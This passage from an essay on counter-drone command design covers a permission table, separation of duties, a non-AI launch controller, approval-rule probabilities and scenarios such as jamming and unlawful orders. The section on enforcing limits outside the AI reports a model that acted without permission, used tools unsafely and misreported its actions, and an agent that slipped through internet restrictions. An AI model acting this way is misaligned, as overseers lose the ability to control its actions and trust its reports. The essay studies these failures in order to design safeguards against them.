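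| Action | Regional commander | Unit commander | Operators | Maintainer | Supplier | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on sensors | Yes | Yes | Either one | For tests | No | No |
| Record and share data | Decides who outside the unit may receive data | May share with those recipients | May view data and add notes | Sees fault records | Gets only what the regional commander releases | Supplies labels, cannot alter the record |
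| Activate interceptors | May order it | Yes, with one operator | One, with the unit commander | No | No | No |
| Widen limits | Yes, in writing and with an end time | No, may only narrow them | No, may only narrow them | No | No | No |
| Approve a target | No | Only if the operators disagree | Both must agree | No | No | Proposes only, except in automatic mode |
| Stop interceptors | Yes | Yes | Either one | Yes | No | One interceptor at a time |
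| Change software | Approves the new version | Chooses when to install it | No | Installs it | Writes it | No |

In automatic mode, which only the regional commander can permit, interceptors attack without separate approval for each target. The AI can call off a single interceptor, for example if a clearer camera image changes the target's label, but it cannot halt all the interceptors, because an enemy who fooled the program could then switch off the base's defence. The supplier can warn the unit about a fault but has no remote switch, so the base avoids the kind of dependence Ukraine had on Starlink.

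### Roles, separate duties and delegation

The table borrows from role-based access control, a method used for computer files and networks in which permissions belong to a post rather than a person. A sergeant receives an operator's permissions when she logs in for a shift and loses them when she logs out. Whoever fills the unit commander's post has all of its permissions, whatever their rank.

In January 2024 a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that an enlisted leader, not an officer, was in charge of the operations centre that night. Army investigators found confusion about roles and a crew that "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions". The radar had shown an unknown object about four minutes before the explosion, but nobody told the base to take cover. In the invented unit, anyone can sound the take-cover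 alarm without asking permission.

Written rules can cause confusion too. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) identified more than 20 Pentagon documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States, and some contradicted one another. The Pentagon's policy office and the services kept different lists of the sites where a special law permits such systems. Navy officials told the inspectors that the contract guards at one site had no authority under that law to operate them. *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations* (Smith, 2026) reports that a newer policy lets trained and certified contractors "support" counter-drone operations. A table like the one above would have to specify whether "support" includes operating the systems.

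That newer policy leaves much more to the commander than the invented scheme does. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a Pentagon fact sheet, says the department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" so that commanders could stay flexible. Flexibility is a reasonable aim in deciding when a drone is a threat, because bases differ and an enemy could exploit a rigid rule, but it is a weaker reason to leave open who may approve a shot. The policy gave commanders 60 days to write local procedures, which could include a permission table.

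Separation of duties means that no one can complete a dangerous task alone. In the invented unit, the supplier writes new software, the maintainer installs it and the regional commander approves it. A strict version would bar anyone from ever holding two of the roles. A small base may need a looser version, in which a sergeant can work as maintainer on Monday and operator on Tuesday, but cannot install new software and then approve the first shots that rely on it.

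A commander who passes on a permission can narrow it but never widen it. Suppose the regional commander allows attacks until 18:00 on uncrewed aircraft that are within 8 kilometres of the base, below 1,000 metres and slower than 250 kilometres an hour. The unit commander passes this permission to the morning shift but excludes a southern corridor that air ambulances use and ends the permission at 14:00. The operators may take only the shots that both commanders allow. The earlier end time applies, so if the unit commander had written 20:00 by mistake, the permission would still have ended at 18:00.

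An end time keeps a permission from staying active after people have forgotten it. The Patriot officer who readied his launchers in 2003 did not know, or did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode. If that mode had lapsed at every change of shift, someone would have had to decide to renew it. However, a permission could lapse during an attack, so the system should warn the unit commander well in advance.

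### Enforcing the limits outside the AI model

If designers enforced these limits only through the AI program's instructions or training, the program that proposes a launch would also be the only check on whether the launch was allowed.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, a recent commercial model, shows the risk. OpenAI dropped the model's planned October release after its researchers raised safety concerns during internal tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, says the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model would continue with a task without asking the user for permission, sometimes turned to outside tools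 even when that might be unsafe, and was not always honest about what it had done.

GPT-6.1 Astra was a general-purpose model. A program that only labels aircraft has far less scope to exceed its instructions, so the evidence is more relevant to a unit that uses a model like Astra to assign interceptors to targets.

In the invented unit, a separate device called the launch controller enforces the limits. It contains no AI, and it connects power to a launcher only if all of these conditions hold:

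- The target's position, altitude and speed are within the limits.
- The permission has not expired.
- The required people have approved this target, or a valid order has put the unit in automatic mode.
- Nobody has stopped the interceptors.

The AI program can send proposals to the controller but has no password for entering approvals or changing limits. The HALO Act would also prohibit a weapon from widening its own limits without human authorization. The controller keeps the record of launches because a model's report of its own actions may be false. The controller is much easier to test than the AI program because it checks only a few conditions.

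Jain describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and avoiding "laziness", in which it gives up when a task becomes difficult. An external controller eases this trade-off. The AI program can propose targets freely because a bad proposal cannot lead to a launch without approval.

However, the controller can verify an aircraft's speed but not its type. It measures speed without the AI program, so it would block a shot at a fighter jet flying at 700 kilometres an hour even if the program had labelled the jet a drone. A helicopter flying at 200 kilometres an hour would pass the same check, so the operators would still have to notice if the program had mislabelled it.

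External limits can also have gaps. Mint reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The launch controller should therefore be the only route to the launchers, and testers who did not build it should try to find another route.

### How many people should approve a shot

Suppose each officer wrongly approves 10 percent of bad orders, such as an order to attack a friendly aircraft, and wrongly blocks 10 percent of good ones. Suppose also that the officers make their mistakes independently. If two officers must both approve an order, the chance that they approve a bad one is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. But either officer can block an order, so the chance that they block a good one is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent. If any two of three officers can decide, the chance of each error is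 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 percent.

In the last column of the table, the officers also share a false sensor picture in 5 percent of the cases involving a bad order, and everyone who sees that picture approves the order.

| Rule | Wrongful block | Wrongful approval | Wrongful approval with a shared false picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer decides | 10% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Two must both agree | 19% | 1% | 6.0% |
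| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% | 7.7% |

Compared with a two-of-three rule, requiring both officers to agree reduces wrongful approvals by 1.8 percentage points but increases wrongful blocks by 16.2 points. If good and bad orders are equally common, the stricter rule is worthwhile only when a wrongful shot does more than nine times as much harm as a wrongful block. If 19 orders in 20 are good, a wrongful shot must do more than 171 times as much harm. That could be true if the shot might hit an airliner and the block would let a small drone reach an empty runway, but not if the drone were heading for a barracks.

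The invented unit uses the two-of-three rule in stages. The two operators vote first, and the unit commander votes only if they disagree, which happens in 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 percent, of cases. The commander can attend to other work the rest of the time.

Extra approvers help less when they share the same false picture. If that happens in 5 percent of cases, two officers who must agree will wrongly approve a bad order with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent instead of 1. Requiring a third officer to agree lowers this only to 5.1 percent and raises wrongful blocks to 27 percent. Separate evidence helps much more. If it reduced the shared false picture to 1 percent of cases, two officers would wrongly approve only about 2 percent of bad orders.

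For this reason, one operator in the invented unit works mainly from the radar and the other from the cameras. Each records an answer before seeing the AI's label or the other's answer. This takes a few seconds longer and works badly in fog, when the camera operator may have to answer "cannot tell" and leave the decision to the unit commander. The Vincennes had several people in its firing sequence, but nobody required any of them to check the altitude separately.

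A team can also miss an attack because everyone is watching the same thing. At Tower 22, the watch team and a powerful camera were following a friendly drone as it came in to land when the unknown object appeared. Investigators thought the attackers might have timed the strike for that moment. The invented unit would keep one operator watching the wider radar picture during landings.

### Why stopping should be easier than starting

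Either operator can stop the interceptors, but activating them takes two people. The rule for activation is stricter because nobody can undo a launch that destroys a crewed aircraft, whereas an operator who stops an attack by mistake can usually resume it within seconds. The person who notices a problem may also be the most junior one present and may not have time to persuade a superior. The maintainer, who has no say over targets, can therefore stop a launch when someone is standing next to a launcher.

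A wrongful stop can also kill people. On 1 March 2026, soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait were sheltering from Iranian attacks when a loudspeaker announced "all clear". They took off their protective gear, and about 20 minutes later a drone that the radar had not detected hit their command post and killed six of them. An Army review described in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) found no fault with the effort to protect them, though some soldiers said commanders had ignored warnings about the site. Staying in the bunkers would probably have helped, but keeping interceptors active might not have, because nobody had detected the drone.

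The next morning, the opposite error occurred in the same country when friendly fire brought down three American F-15s. Defenders who face both dangers within a day cannot assume that stopping is always the safe choice.

The invented scheme reduces the harm of a wrongful stop by limiting its scope and duration:

- An operator can block an attack on one target and leave the others under attack.
- A general pause lasts 60 seconds unless the unit commander extends it.
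- After a pause the unit returns to approving each target, even if it was in automatic mode before.
- Switching off the radar requires the unit commander, because a base without radar cannot judge whether to resume firing.

The pause can safely lapse because nothing launches afterwards without new approvals. An operator who still has doubts can vote against each target.

### The counter-drone memo: explaining a refusal

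Officials can find it safer to refuse permission, because a wrongful shot leaves wreckage and leads to an investigation, while a wrongful refusal may go unnoticed until an attack succeeds. Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memo of September 2026 tries to change that. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesman for Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office, describes the approach as "treating administrative delay as risk".

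In the corrected copy, dated 5 November, Hegseth tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, Vincent found. This copy differs from the September version mostly in which lawyers handle the reviews. According to ExecutiveGov, the September version also required a signed explanation for every rejected request and gave each approval hurdle an owner, a deadline and a way to escalate it to higher officials.

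The memo does not change the rules on operational use, so these duties apply to people who decide requests in offices and do not require an operator to justify holding fire. That boundary is sensible because an operator who had to write a justification before stopping a launch might let it go ahead.

In the invented unit, a regional commander who refuses a request to widen the limits must sign a written reason and send a copy to an office outside the region. Published accounts of the Pentagon memo describe no matching duty to explain an approval, which could make a cautious official more likely to approve. The scheme therefore requires a signed reason for approvals too. Operators who order a stop explain why after the shift, and their superiors cannot punish them for an honest mistake.

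### An ordinary attack

The radar detects six aircraft 12 kilometres away, flying towards the base at 150 kilometres an hour without answering transponder queries. At that speed, they would reach the base in 4 minutes and 48 seconds. The AI program labels all six as attack drones, and the operators need 15 seconds to judge each one, or 90 seconds in total. The drones reach the 8-kilometre limit after 96 seconds, by which time both operators have approved all six targets. The controller releases six interceptors, which fly at 300 kilometres an hour and meet the drones about 5.3 kilometres from the base.

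Twenty drones arriving together would overwhelm this procedure. To hit a drone at least 1 kilometre from the base, an interceptor must launch before the drone comes within 1.5 kilometres. That gives the operators 252 seconds, enough to judge 16 drones, and the other four would get through.

The regional commander can prepare for such an attack by permitting automatic mode for up to ten minutes at a time, within 3 kilometres of the base, against aircraft that fly towards it and do not answer. The unit commander and one operator switch this mode on together. As with the Patriot launchers, activating the interceptors includes the authority to fire, and the operators can only veto. They should first veto fire on the aircraft most likely to be friendly, instead of working through the list in order. The speed limit still protects most jets, but not helicopters or friendly drones.

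### A lost link

Suppose jamming cuts the link to regional headquarters at 11:00. The regional commander's permission stays valid until 18:00, and the unit commander can renew the shift's permission up to that time. Nobody at the base can widen it, because if losing the link gave the unit more freedom, an impatient commander would have a reason to cut the link deliberately.

The link may still be down at 18:00. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General notes that US installations always keep the right to defend themselves against a hostile act or clear hostile intent. Disarming the base completely would make that right hard to use, so the controller keeps a narrow permanent permission to engage drones within 2 kilometres that are flying towards the base, subject to the usual approvals. The jamming still gives the enemy some advantage, because the interceptors now have a much shorter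 reach.

An interceptor can also lose its own link in flight. It may finish its attack if its predicted impact is within ten seconds, or about 830 metres at its speed. Otherwise it breaks off and lands in an empty field. The HALO Act sets no such time limit for a target that an operator has already selected. The ten-second rule lowers the risk of hitting something that has changed since the operator approved the attack, but strong jamming could make interceptors break off when they would have stopped a real attack.

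### A disputed target

An aircraft approaches from the south-west, just outside the air-ambulance corridor. It is 6 kilometres away and flying at 150 kilometres an hour. The AI program labels it an attack drone with a score of 94 percent. The radar operator approves the attack, but the camera operator thinks the shape is a helicopter and votes against attacking.

The unit commander has 108 seconds before the aircraft is too close to intercept safely. She looks at the camera image herself, because the AI's score and the radar operator's vote both rely partly on the same radar data. She also calls civilian air traffic control, a source that neither operator has used. After 40 seconds the controllers confirm that an ambulance helicopter has strayed from its route, and she blocks the shot.

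If air traffic control had not answered, she would have had to decide from the image alone. By default, the scheme requires the unit to sound the alarm and hold fire whenever a person has reported seeing a crewed aircraft and nobody has been able to rule it out. People in shelters would probably survive a small drone, but not necessarily one with a large warhead, so the unit commander can override the default if the radar operator still agrees with her.

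### An unlawful order

Suppose the regional commander orders the unit to shoot down an air ambulance carrying wounded enemy soldiers. Firing on an ambulance that is doing only medical work is plainly unlawful. The order also conflicts with a fixed rule in the controller against attacking crewed aircraft, which the commander cannot remove by widening the limits. Removing it would take new software, and both the supplier and the maintainer could refuse to help.

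The controller relies on people to enter the type of aircraft they see, so the crew could get around the rule by recording the helicopter as a drone. The ordinary rule would then apply, and two of the unit's three people could approve the shot. If each person independently had a 60 percent chance of refusing, at least two would refuse and block the shot about 65 percent of the time. If a single refusal were enough to block it, the figure would be about 94 percent.

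The scheme therefore treats a legal objection differently from doubt about a target. An operator who marks an order as unlawful blocks that shot until a legal adviser outside the regional commander's chain of command has reviewed the order. The two-of-three rule still applies to aircraft within 2 kilometres that are flying towards the base, because there is no time for a review. An operator could misuse legal objections to obstruct lawful attacks, but the record would show the operator's name and reason.

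A careful regional commander might instead lie and claim that the enemy had captured a remotely piloted ambulance and packed it with explosives. All three people could then approve the shot in good faith, and the legal adviser might believe the story too. To make such a lie harder, the scheme requires headquarters to send its evidence with the order. The unit commander must then check that evidence against a source that headquarters does not control, such as air traffic control or the hospital expecting the patients.
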